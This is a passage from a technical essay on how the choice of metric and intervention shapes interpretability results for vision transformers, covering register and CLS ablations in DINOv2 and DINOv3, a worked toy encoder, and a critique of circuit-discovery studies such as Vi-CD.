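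with both counts taken over the whole dataset, and mIoU is the average over classes. If 100 patches show dogs and the probe labels 80 of them "dog", plus 20 patches of something else, the overlap for dogs is 80/120, or 0.67. Each class counts equally, however rare it is. Pascal VOC, a common benchmark, has 21 classes including background. If bottles cover 0.5% of the patches and an ablation makes the probe miss all of them, patch accuracy falls by at most 0.5 points, but mIoU can fall by almost 5.

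Correspondence can be measured without labels or a probe by matching patches between two overlapping crops of one photograph. The researcher runs both crops through the model with the intervention in place and finds the most similar patch in the second crop for each patch in the first. The crop coordinates give the true match, and the score is the share of correct matches. A match usually counts as correct if it lands within one patch of the true position. On DINOv2's 16 × 16 grid, that allows up to 9 of 256 positions, so guessing would score about 3.5%. A harder version, SPair-71k, uses matching points on different photographs of the same kind of object.

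The per-patch cosine compares each patch token with the same token in the clean run and averages over patches. Like a distance on the CLS token, it has no sign and no natural scale. The average can also hide local damage. If 10 of 256 patches drop from a cosine of 1 to 0 and the rest stay at 1, the average is still 0.96.

Cosines between patches are also hard to interpret when a few dimensions dominate, so centring is worth doing here too. *ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found this dominance in CLIP ViT-B/16, where the largest values in the residual stream were nearly 90 times higher at the last layer than in earlier ones, and most patches peaked in the same few channels.

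Mean overlap and the share of correct matches both change in steps, so neither works for attribution patching. For segmentation, the researcher can average a logit difference, such as "dog" minus "grass", over the object's patches. For correspondence, a smooth substitute is the cosine similarity to the correct patch minus the average similarity to the others.

### Zeroing the CLS token and the registers

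Parodi and colleagues used all three metrics to study what the CLS token and registers do. They compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. They replaced either the CLS token or all the registers with zeros after every block, so that no later layer could use what a block had written there. They measured ImageNet classification with a linear probe on the CLS token, nearest-neighbour retrieval, correspondence between crops, and segmentation on Pascal VOC.

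The table shows the change in percentage points for the small (ViT-S) models.

| Model | Zeroed | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, no registers | CLS | −73.1 | −15.9 | −37.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers | CLS | −67.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Registers | −18.9 | −4.8 | −9.6 |
| DINOv3 | CLS | −61.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3 | Registers | −36.6 | −21.1 | −30.9 |

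In the models with registers, zeroing the CLS token hardly affects the patch features, whereas zeroing the registers damages them. The ViT-B models show the same pattern. Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's correspondence score by 18.2 to 21.1 points, whether a match had to be exact or could be one or two patches off.

Zeroing the registers in the small DINOv2 lowered its retrieval score by only 0.6 points. This is weak evidence that little changed, because the test is so easy. The test makes two altered views of each of 2,000 images and checks whether a view's nearest neighbour is the other view of the same image. DINOv2 without registers scores 99.7%. A model could lose much of the information that distinguishes a terrier from a spaniel and still match two views of the same photograph.

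Parodi and colleagues don't state whether they froze each probe or retrained it for every condition, so the 18.9-point drop could come from a shift common to all images or from a loss of class information.

### Does the metric read the position that changed?

Zeroing the CLS token reduced classification accuracy to 0.1% in every model, which is chance for 1,000 classes. This result is not evidence about the token's role in the computation, because the intervention also zeroes the token after the last block, where the probe reads it. The probe then receives the same input for every image and makes the same prediction. Accuracy would also fall to chance in an encoder whose CLS token did nothing until the last block.

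Parodi and colleagues also replaced the CLS token with its average over images and again got 0.1%. They conclude that its content is specific to each image. That is surely true, since a probe can read the class from the token, but this result doesn't show it, because any constant would have given 0.1%. A researcher could test whether earlier layers need the CLS token by zeroing it up to the second-to-last block and letting the last block write to it freely. Another option is a metric that doesn't read the CLS token, such as the segmentation probe, which reads only patch tokens. The probe's 37.1-point loss in DINOv2 must therefore have come through attention, and it shows that zeroing the CLS token disturbs the other positions.

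The same check applies to any patching or ablation experiment. Before running it, the researcher writes down which positions the metric reads, at which layer, and which positions the intervention overwrites. If the intervention overwrites everything the metric reads, the score is fixed in advance. Overwriting with a constant gives chance performance, and overwriting with another image's activation gives that image's answer. If the intervention changes only positions that the metric doesn't read, and no attention block follows, the effect is exactly zero. The score can be informative about the computation only when the change has to pass through later layers to reach the metric.

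| Metric | What it reads |
|---|---|
| CLS probe, CLIP similarity | CLS token at the output |
| DINOv2's default ImageNet head | CLS token from the last four layers, and the patch average |
| Segmentation probe, correspondence, per-patch cosine | Patch tokens at the output |
| Attention-based segmentation | Attention weights from the CLS token to the patches in the last block |

A probe's input can also include registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* evaluates several input combinations, one of which joins the CLS token, the patch average and all the registers. Zeroing the registers would remove part of that probe's input as well as change the model's computation.

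You can't always tell from a metric's name what it is computed from. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, compute "zero-shot segmentation" from attention weights, not patch outputs. They average the last block's attention from the CLS token to the patches over all heads, and count every patch with above-average attention as part of the object. Ablating the last block's MLP can't change the score, because the model computes these attention weights before the MLP runs. Their training method raised the score from 63.7 to 67.3 on ImageNet images, while nearest-neighbour classification fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

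*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports both kinds of segmentation score for DINOv2 ViT-L. With trained registers, the model scores lower than the original on the attention-based test (33.9 against 38.3) but higher with a linear probe on the patch tokens (49.1 against 48.2). The two tests use different datasets, so the readout may not explain the whole difference. Still, a claim that registers help or hurt segmentation should specify the test.

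### Zeros against plausible replacements

The losses in the register experiment depend on the intervention as well as the metric. A vector of zeros is unlike the values a register normally takes. To find out how much of the damage this caused, Parodi and colleagues tried three other replacements, again after every block: the register's average at that layer over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and the registers of other images in the batch. The table below covers the small models.

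| Model | Registers | Classification (%) | Correspondence (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Patch cosine to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | Unchanged | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Average | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Other images' registers | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 0.952 |
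| DINOv3 | Unchanged | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| DINOv3 | Zeros | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| DINOv3 | Average | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| DINOv3 | Noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| DINOv3 | Other images' registers | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

All three plausible replacements score within about 1 point of the unmodified model on every task, and the ViT-B models show the same pattern. The registers' image-specific content therefore seems to matter little for these tasks, even though a probe can read class information from individual registers. The counting study likewise showed that a probe can find information the model doesn't need.

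Attention probably explains much of the damage from zeroing the registers. In the last layer, the CLS token gives 17.9% of its attention to the registers in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3. Suppose a head gives 30% of its weight to registers, which supply a nearly constant vector $r$, and 70% to patches, which supply $p$. Its output is $0.3r + 0.7p$. If zeroing the registers moves their weight to the patches, the output becomes $p$. On every image, the constant part disappears and the patch part becomes 1.4 times as large. The layers above never received such inputs in training. Parodi and colleagues measured the change in attention patterns with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, it was 0.177 after zeroing and 0.001 after averaging.

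Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered classification accuracy by at most 1 point in the small models. The models are therefore sensitive to zeros specifically at the register positions.

Parodi and colleagues take the patch cosines as evidence that the replacements changed the internal representations. That is reasonable for DINOv2, where the cosines are 0.95 to 0.96. For DINOv3 they are 0.998 or more, so the patch features hardly changed and, unsurprisingly, neither did task performance. Either DINOv3's registers are nearly the same for every image, or the patches hardly use the part that varies. Comparing the registers across images would show which is true.

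Earlier work suggests that the registers are nearly constant. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced every register with its average at every layer of four DINOv2 models. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest. They argue that registers act as learned biases, fixed vectors that attention adds whatever the image shows. Parodi and colleagues add evidence from segmentation and correspondence, and tests with noise and other images' registers.

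*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* found a similar contrast in a CLIP model without registers. Zeroing the few neurons that create its outlier tokens reduced zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. With those neurons still zeroed, giving each attention head a fixed key and value, averaged over 1,000 images, restored accuracy to 71.3%.

Zeroing the registers shows that the model fails without them, which matters to someone who wants to delete them to save computation. To trace where the model stores information about a particular image, one needs the average or the swap instead, which would give a register effect close to zero.

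This also casts doubt on how Parodi and colleagues interpret the 37.1-point segmentation loss from zeroing the CLS token in DINOv2 without registers. They take it as evidence that the patches depend on the CLS token and that registers remove this dependence. But they report results with an averaged CLS token only for classification, where accuracy had to be at chance. Without registers, the CLS token may itself supply something like the constant vector $r$, in which case zeroing it would overstate its importance in the same way. Measuring segmentation with an averaged or swapped CLS token would settle the question and take one more pass over the images.

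### When patch-level metrics disagree

Segmentation and correspondence can also move in opposite directions. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DINO models of four sizes with and without iBOT, a loss that makes the network predict its teacher's output for hidden patches. Adding iBOT improved segmentation at every size. It substantially weakened correspondence in ViT-S and ViT-B, but correspondence stayed about the same or improved in ViT-L and ViT-H.

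For example, iBOT's ViT-B model tended to swap the identities of two overlapping dogs when tracking them in a video. A segmentation probe gives both dogs the same label, so it can't detect the mistake. An attention head that distinguishes the two dogs could therefore matter a great deal for correspondence but not at all for segmentation.

Neither metric captures how well simple properties of a patch, such as average colour, edge directions and texture, can be predicted from its token. Weng and colleagues measure this by fitting a linear regression and scoring it by the share of variance it explains on new images. In the last block of ViT-L and ViT-H, iBOT lowered all six scores even though correspondence improved. A researcher studying where an encoder represents colour could use the same regression, fitted on clean features, as the metric for a patching experiment.

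Correspondence scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Weng and colleagues match a small crop against the whole image and count a patch as correct if its match falls anywhere inside the crop's original region. For a crop covering a quarter of the image, random guessing would score 25% under this rule, compared with about 3.5% under the one-patch rule.

A component that the model relies on elsewhere can have a negative effect on a patch-level metric. Lan and colleagues segmented images with CLIP ViT-B/16 by matching each patch token to the text vectors of the class names. The mIoU was 4.4 with the normal patch tokens, 11.6 with only the last attention block's output, and 0.01 with only the rest of the residual stream. The combined direct contribution of the earlier layers to the patch tokens therefore lowers this score, although the last attention block needs it as input.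 CLIP's training matches text only to the CLS token, so the result may reflect how poorly the patch tokens align with text more than how much spatial information the earlier layers encode.

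## How the metric changes which components rank first

Metrics other than segmentation and correspondence can also rank the same components differently. The reasons are easiest to see in an encoder small enough to calculate by hand.

### Nine metrics on a toy encoder

Suppose the final representation has three entries, which hold evidence for "dog", "breed" and "background". Four components write to it:

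- A = (3, 0, 0) adds dog evidence.
- B = (0, 1, 0) adds evidence for the Pembroke breed.
- C = (0, 0, 4) describes the background.
- D = (1, −0.5, 0) adds some dog evidence but points to the wrong breed.

The component vectors sum to $z$ = (4, 0.5, 4). The class weights are (1, 1, 0) for Pembroke, (1, −1, 0) for Cardigan and (−1, 0, 0) for revolver, so the logits are 4.5, 3.5 and −4, and the model gives Pembroke a probability of 0.73. The model has no LayerNorm and no later layers, so removing a component just subtracts its vector from $z$.

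Removing B leaves (4, −0.5, 4). The Pembroke and Cardigan logits swap, so the model now predicts Cardigan, but the cosine between the old and new vectors is 31.75/32.25 = 0.984, a distance of only 0.016. Removing C leaves (4, 0.5, 0), which changes no logit, but the cosine falls to 0.71, a distance of 0.29.

The table shows how far each metric falls when one component is missing or, for KL divergence and cosine distance, how far it rises from zero. The prompt-pair row uses the class weights as CLIP text vectors, with each of these vectors and $z$ scaled to length 1. The background probe is a linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1).

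| Metric | A | B | C | D | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pembroke logit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Pembroke minus Cardigan | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | B |
| Pembroke minus revolver | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | A |
| Centred Pembroke logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | A |
| Pembroke probability | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.15 | B |
| KL divergence | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.08 | B |
| Prompt pair, Pembroke minus Cardigan | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.15 | B |
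| Cosine distance | 0.14 | 0.016 | 0.29 | 0.016 | C |
| Background probe | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | C |

Three different components come first. D never does, but it comes second under KL and last under Pembroke minus Cardigan.

### Why the rankings disagree

The target direction accounts for the largest differences. Pembroke minus Cardigan is (0, 2, 0), which is zero on the dog axis because both classes are dogs. Pembroke minus revolver is (2, 1, 0), which puts twice as much weight on "dog" as on "breed". A therefore scores 0 with Cardigan as the foil and 6 with revolver.

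Saturation explains why A scores only 0.04 under probability. Without A, revolver's probability rises almost 400-fold, but only from 0.00015 to 0.057, and most of that increase comes out of Pembroke's 0.73. Pembroke's margin over revolver, however, falls from 8.5 to 2.5.

The sign of the effect distinguishes B from D. Removing B makes the model choose the wrong breed, while removing D raises the Pembroke probability to 0.88. Cosine distance gives both components 0.016, and KL ranks D above A even though the model does better without D. Ranking signed metrics by absolute value causes the same problem, since D then also comes second under Pembroke minus Cardigan.

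C comes first under cosine distance because of variation that no class weight reads. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, make this point about Euclidean distance and cosine similarity in general. Both treat every direction as equally meaningful, although whatever uses the features may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Their alternative starts from the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the features. For a small change $v$ in the features, the squared change in the output is

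$$\lVert Jv \rVert^2 = v^\top J^\top J\, v.$$

In the toy encoder, $J$ consists of the three rows of class weights, so $J^\top J$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 0. Removing a component $(a, b, c)$ moves the logits by $\sqrt{3a^2 + 2b^2}$. That gives 5.2 for A, 1.4 for B, 0 for C and 1.9 for D, so C drops from first place to last.

Bond and colleagues measured how concentrated this sensitivity is in real models. In the depth-estimation model Depth Anything V2, the 20 most sensitive directions at an early layer accounted for 95.6% of the total, although a ViT-Base feature map has nearly 200,000 dimensions. For DINOv2's CLS output, the top 20 directions at layer 10 accounted for only 33.4%. Distance in feature space is therefore a particularly poor guide to what the depth model uses. The calculation holds only for small changes, so it may not apply to removing a whole component.

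Whether a direction is unread depends on the probe. A researcher who used the same encoder to recognize scenes would train something like the background probe and find that only component C matters.

In the prompt-pair row, A and C score −0.05 only because removing either one shortens $z$. Both score zero when the length of $z$ is held fixed.

A carefully matched corrupted image can remove much of the difference between the metrics' rankings. Suppose that the corrupted run shows a Cardigan against the same background, and only B changes, to (0, −1, 0). Copying A, C or D from the clean run then does nothing, while copying B restores $z$ exactly. B's recovered fraction is 1 under every metric except the background probe, whose value is 4 in both runs, so the fraction is 0/0 and undefined. Real image pairs differ in more than one component, but the closer the pair, the less the rankings can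 differ between metrics.

### Circuits selected by logits and judged by accuracy

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used different metrics to find components and to check them. Their method, Vi-CD, looks for circuits made of edges. An edge is a connection through which one component's output enters another's input. They searched for circuits in a supervised ViT-B and in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an openly released version of CLIP:

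1. For each class, take 128 ImageNet images that the model classifies correctly. Make a corrupted copy of each by cutting out the object and filling the hole with plausible background.
2. Go through the edges one at a time, replacing the signal on each with its value from the corrupted run.
3. If the selection metric hardly changes, leave that edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise keep it in the circuit.
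4. Run the model with only the surviving edges intact and measure its accuracy on the class.

Żukowska and colleagues gave all the heads in an attention block a single shared input to reduce the number of edges. On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The strongest baseline, the gradient-based method EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy.

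Their selection metric is the "target logit difference". They argue against KL divergence because most vision classifiers have no fixed token dictionary, so comparing whole distributions is less closely aligned with classification. This argument is weak for the two models they studied. KL is well defined for both, since the ViT-B has a fixed list of 1,000 classes and they scored OpenCLIP against text vectors for the same 1,000 names. A better reason to avoid KL is that a class circuit concerns one class. In the toy encoder, KL ranks D second for making the model less sure of Pembroke, and it would also count changes among classes unrelated to corgis.

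Żukowska and colleagues also ran both selection rules, with 15 thresholds for each. They plotted accuracy against the share of edges removed, but the accompanying text describes only the set-up, not which rule did better. The plot doesn't show whether the two rules kept the same edges. Two circuits can match in size and accuracy but share few edges, so testing how the metric changes the ranking would require comparing the edge lists.

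The scale of OpenCLIP's logits may have put KL at a disadvantage on that model. In the main experiments, the logit-difference thresholds were 0.016 to 0.072 for ViT-B but 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP. Żukowska and colleagues probably used raw cosines as OpenCLIP's logits. They describe the logits as the dot product of the image and text embeddings and mention no multiplier. Multiplying the OpenCLIP thresholds by CLIP's usual 100 gives about 0.05 to 0.1, which overlaps the ViT-B range.

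If the logits omit CLIP's multiplier, this only rescales the logit difference, but it changes what KL measures. Two classes with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 have probabilities in a ratio of 1.22 without the multiplier and about 500 million with it. Without it, all 1,000 classes would have nearly equal probabilities, and the KL score for a Pembroke circuit would mostly reflect the other 999 classes. The OpenCLIP thresholds for KL, from 0.00000005 to 0.00002, are about the size expected in that case. KL is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, so these thresholds correspond to standard deviations of 0.0003 to 0.006.

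KL values that small are also hard to compute accurately. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested PyTorch's KL functions in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. The usual formulas subtract nearly equal numbers, so rounding errors swamp the result when the two distributions are close. In three circuit-discovery experiments on GPT-2 models in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 19%, 46% and 59% of the edge scores were negative or off by more than 10%. The errors were concentrated in scores below about 0.000001, where they change which small edges pass a threshold. Vi-CD's lowest KL thresholds are 20 times smaller than that. Yang and colleagues didn't test vision models, and Żukowska and colleagues don't state how they computed KL, but a researcher who repeats the comparison should compute KL from the logits in 64-bit arithmetic.

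### What "target logit difference" compares

Żukowska and colleagues never define their selection metric. It could be the change in the target class's logit when an edge is corrupted. It could also be the change in the target's logit minus another class's, as in the language-model convention, but they name no foil for the class circuits. In the toy encoder, a circuit for Pembroke would keep A first if the metric used Pembroke's logit alone. With Cardigan as the foil, it would keep B first and would not need A.

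The pruning rule is unclear too. In the main text, Żukowska and colleagues remove an edge if the loss from removing it is small, but in the appendix they keep edges below the threshold and prune those above it. One of these is presumably a mistake. The code for Vi-CD would settle both questions, but it doesn't seem to be public yet.

The definition of the metric also affects the comparison with the baselines. Żukowska and colleagues used the plain target logit for the gradient-based methods. If Vi-CD used a foil, its tenfold gain in sparsity combines the effects of a better search and a different metric. If it also used the target logit, the gain comes from the search alone.

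The circuits for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis share many more edges with each other than with the revolver circuit, which most resembles those for rifles and assault rifles. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the model reuses its pathways for similar classes. That is plausible, but the corrupted images also help explain the overlap. They contain no dogs, so any edge that carries "dog" matters in both corgi circuits. With Cardigans as the corrupted images and Cardigan as the foil, most of the shared edges would probably drop out of the Pembroke circuit.

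### Accuracy as the check

Żukowska and colleagues say that the metric for judging a circuit should differ from the one used to select it. This is good practice because a circuit chosen to preserve a quantity will naturally score well on it. They separate the two only partially, however, because they also set the thresholds so that circuits retained more than 80% of the accuracy.

Accuracy is also a lenient check. In the toy encoder, a circuit consisting of B alone, one component out of four, gives logits of 1 for Pembroke, −1 for Cardigan and 0 for revolver. It gets the answer right, although the margin over revolver falls from 8.5 to 1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* raises the related concern that faithfulness and completeness reflect only the model's final performance and don't ensure that a circuit matches the model's internal computation.

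Vi-CD tests each class circuit only on images of that class, so a Pembroke circuit that labelled every image Pembroke would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes and testing the result on images of both. They report that the merged circuits can tell the classes apart without further training.

Their steering experiments are a more independent check. They found circuits for 13 words that mislead OpenCLIP when pasted onto an image, then subtracted the direction associated with the text along each circuit's edges. For large text, the share of images classified as the pasted word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The small loss of accuracy is more informative than the reduction in misclassification, which is partly by design because they report the steering strength at which attack success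 falls by 90%. With text along the image border, accuracy on clean images fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

### Comparisons on the same model

Few studies rank the components of one vision model by several metrics and report how far the rankings agree.

*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) studies the ability of a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, to complete illusory squares. The researchers zeroed each of the decoder's 128 attention heads and ranked the heads separately by three measures of the completed square, including how accurately the model drew the boundary. Removing the top-ranked heads generally did more damage than removing the same number in 20 random orders. This shows that each ranking finds heads that matter by its own measure, but it doesn't show that the measures pick the same heads. The researchers also ranked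 and tested the heads on the same images, which favours the rankings over the random orders.

*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranks the heads of three video transformers, VideoMAE, VideoMAE V2 and V-JEPA 2, by their importance for an action task, then keeps only the top or bottom half. Keeping the top half better preserves the structure of the representations, measured by how similarly the pruned and full models arrange the same set of videos. The task and representation metrics therefore agree to some extent, but comparing halves is too coarse to show whether they share the same top ten heads.

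Closely related metrics can rank components almost identically. Bond and colleagues scored image tokens by how much they affect a model's estimate of the camera's position and angle. They measured the change in that estimate in two ways, one of which accounts for the geometry of rotations, and the two token rankings had a rank correlation of 0.995. Quite different metrics can also agree. In DINOv2, Parodi and colleagues found that the register whose removal disrupted attention most also gave a probe the most class information. With four registers, the same one would rank first on both measures by chance one time in four.

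Evidence from language models is similar. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares KL with similarity to a reference vector inside the model. It reports that both metrics found nearly the same heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on a task where the instruction is to answer in English capital letters. The two metrics have much the same target, since the researchers chose the reference vector for the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also compares KL with logit and probability differences. It reports that KL led to no qualitatively different conclusions, though KL became infinite for one model because some probabilities rounded to exactly zero.

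These results are consistent with the toy encoder, where Pembroke probability and Pembroke minus Cardigan rank the same component first. Metrics with nearly the same target direction should agree in this way.

### Measuring the disagreement

A researcher who wants to know how much a ranking depends on the metric can measure it with the activations from a single experiment:

1. Compute every metric on the same images, with the same intervention.
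2. Check that the clean and corrupted scores differ enough to divide by.
3. Compute the rank correlation over all components, and the overlap between the top $k$ under each pair of metrics.
4. Resample the images to see how stable each ranking is on its own.
5. Ablate each metric's top $k$ together, and score the result with the other metrics on new images.
6. Repeat step 5 with random components from the same layers.

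Keeping the intervention fixed matters because changing it can affect scores as much as changing the metric can. The LessWrong post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments vary and finds that faithfulness scores for published language-model circuits are highly sensitive to them.

For step 2, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of how vision-language models read bar charts, reports that no sample had a clean-to-corrupted gap below 0.000001. This rules out division by zero, but a small gap can still make the fractions unreliable. A better minimum gap is several times the amount the metric varies across slightly different crops of the same image. Each metric needs its own check, because the gap can be large under one metric and zero under another, as with the background probe.

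Rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap can give opposite impressions. Yang and colleagues compared KL scores computed in low-precision arithmetic with accurate ones for the same edges of GPT-2 models, and the table shows some of their results. IOI is the task of choosing between names such as "Mary" and "John", and Greater-than involves comparing numbers. FP32 is ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit formats.

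| Setting | Wrong scores | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small, FP16 | 81.4% | 0.74 | 96.3% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small, BF16 | 2.5% | 0.99 | 84.9% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small, FP16 | 6.8% | 0.95 | 69.8% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium, FP32 | 58.8% | 0.94 | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium, FP16 | 81.1% | 0.47 | 37.5% |

In the Greater-than row, nearly a third of the top edges are missing despite a correlation of 0.95. In the first row, the correlation is only 0.74, but almost all the top edges are correct, because errors among thousands of tiny scores lower the correlation without changing which edges rank highest. A circuit usually contains only high-ranking components, so the overlap among top edges is more relevant than the correlation.

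With few components, near-ties can strongly affect the rank correlation. In the toy encoder, the correlation between the centred logit and cosine distance rankings is −0.4. Components B and D differ by only 0.0003 under cosine distance, and swapping their ranks changes the correlation to −0.2.

The overlap between two metrics' top-ranked heads should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two lists of 10 heads drawn at random from ViT-Base's 144 share 0.7 heads on average, and three or more about 2% of the time. But most metrics rank heads in late layers higher, where direct effects are larger, so two lists can overlap for that reason alone. Drawing the random lists from the same layers as the real ones gives a fairer baseline.

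The upper limit on overlap between metrics is also below 100%, because the same metric gives different rankings on different images. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class circuit 20 times, with a new sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that circuits of equal size shared 75% to 89% of their edges. If the circuits found with logit difference and KL shared 80% of their edges, the choice of metric might therefore have made no difference. Agreement between runs improved steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, so using more images makes it easier to detect an effect of the metric.

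A bootstrap estimates this instability from one set of images. The researcher draws images at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the ranking, and repeats this about 1,000 times. Reporting how often each component stays in the top $k$ is more useful than reporting its rank. Every component and metric should use the same resampled images. Suppose two heads have average effects of 0.30 and 0.27, each with a standard error of 0.05. If their errors were independent, the heads would swap places in about a third of the samples. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9 because both heads respond to the same images, they would swap in about 9%.

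Two metrics may rank entirely different heads at the top because the heads are interchangeable or because the metrics track different things. Step 5 distinguishes these cases by ablating the top heads from one metric's list and scoring the damage with the other metric. In the toy encoder, ablating C, the top component under cosine distance, changes Pembroke minus Cardigan by exactly 0.

Ablating random components shows how much of that damage any ablation would cause. In another of Żukowska and colleagues' experiments, OpenCLIP matched harmless images to captions with added danger words 11.7% of the time. Steering along the edges of weapon circuits reduced this rate to about 5%. Steering along the same number of random edges reduced it to about 9%, which is roughly 40% of the reduction from steering along the circuits. Without this control, the whole reduction would have seemed to be due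 to the circuits.

### Should the metrics agree?

Arguably, none of this disagreement is a problem. The two foils and cosine distance measure different things, so matching results would be suspicious.

The objection is right about the target direction and about variation the metric doesn't measure. If one paper reports that C is the most important component of the toy encoder and another reports that B is, both can be correct. They seem to conflict only because neither specifies what the component is important for. The more specific claim that removing B makes the model prefer Cardigan to Pembroke avoids the conflict and is testable.

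Two metrics can rank components differently even when they share the same target, because of saturation, rounding errors, changes in the length of $z$ or tiny denominators. A researcher can test for these causes by recomputing the scores with the same target and foil on the logit scale, in 64-bit arithmetic and with the length of $z$ fixed. If the metrics still disagree, they probably differ in target direction or sign.

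The objection also makes it too easy to explain away a bad result, because a researcher whose ranking fails under a second metric can always say that the second metric measured something else. Stating the target, the foil and the images before computing any rankings makes that harder. In Vi-CD's case, it would also have settled whether the Pembroke circuit is supposed to distinguish a corgi from an empty background or from another corgi.
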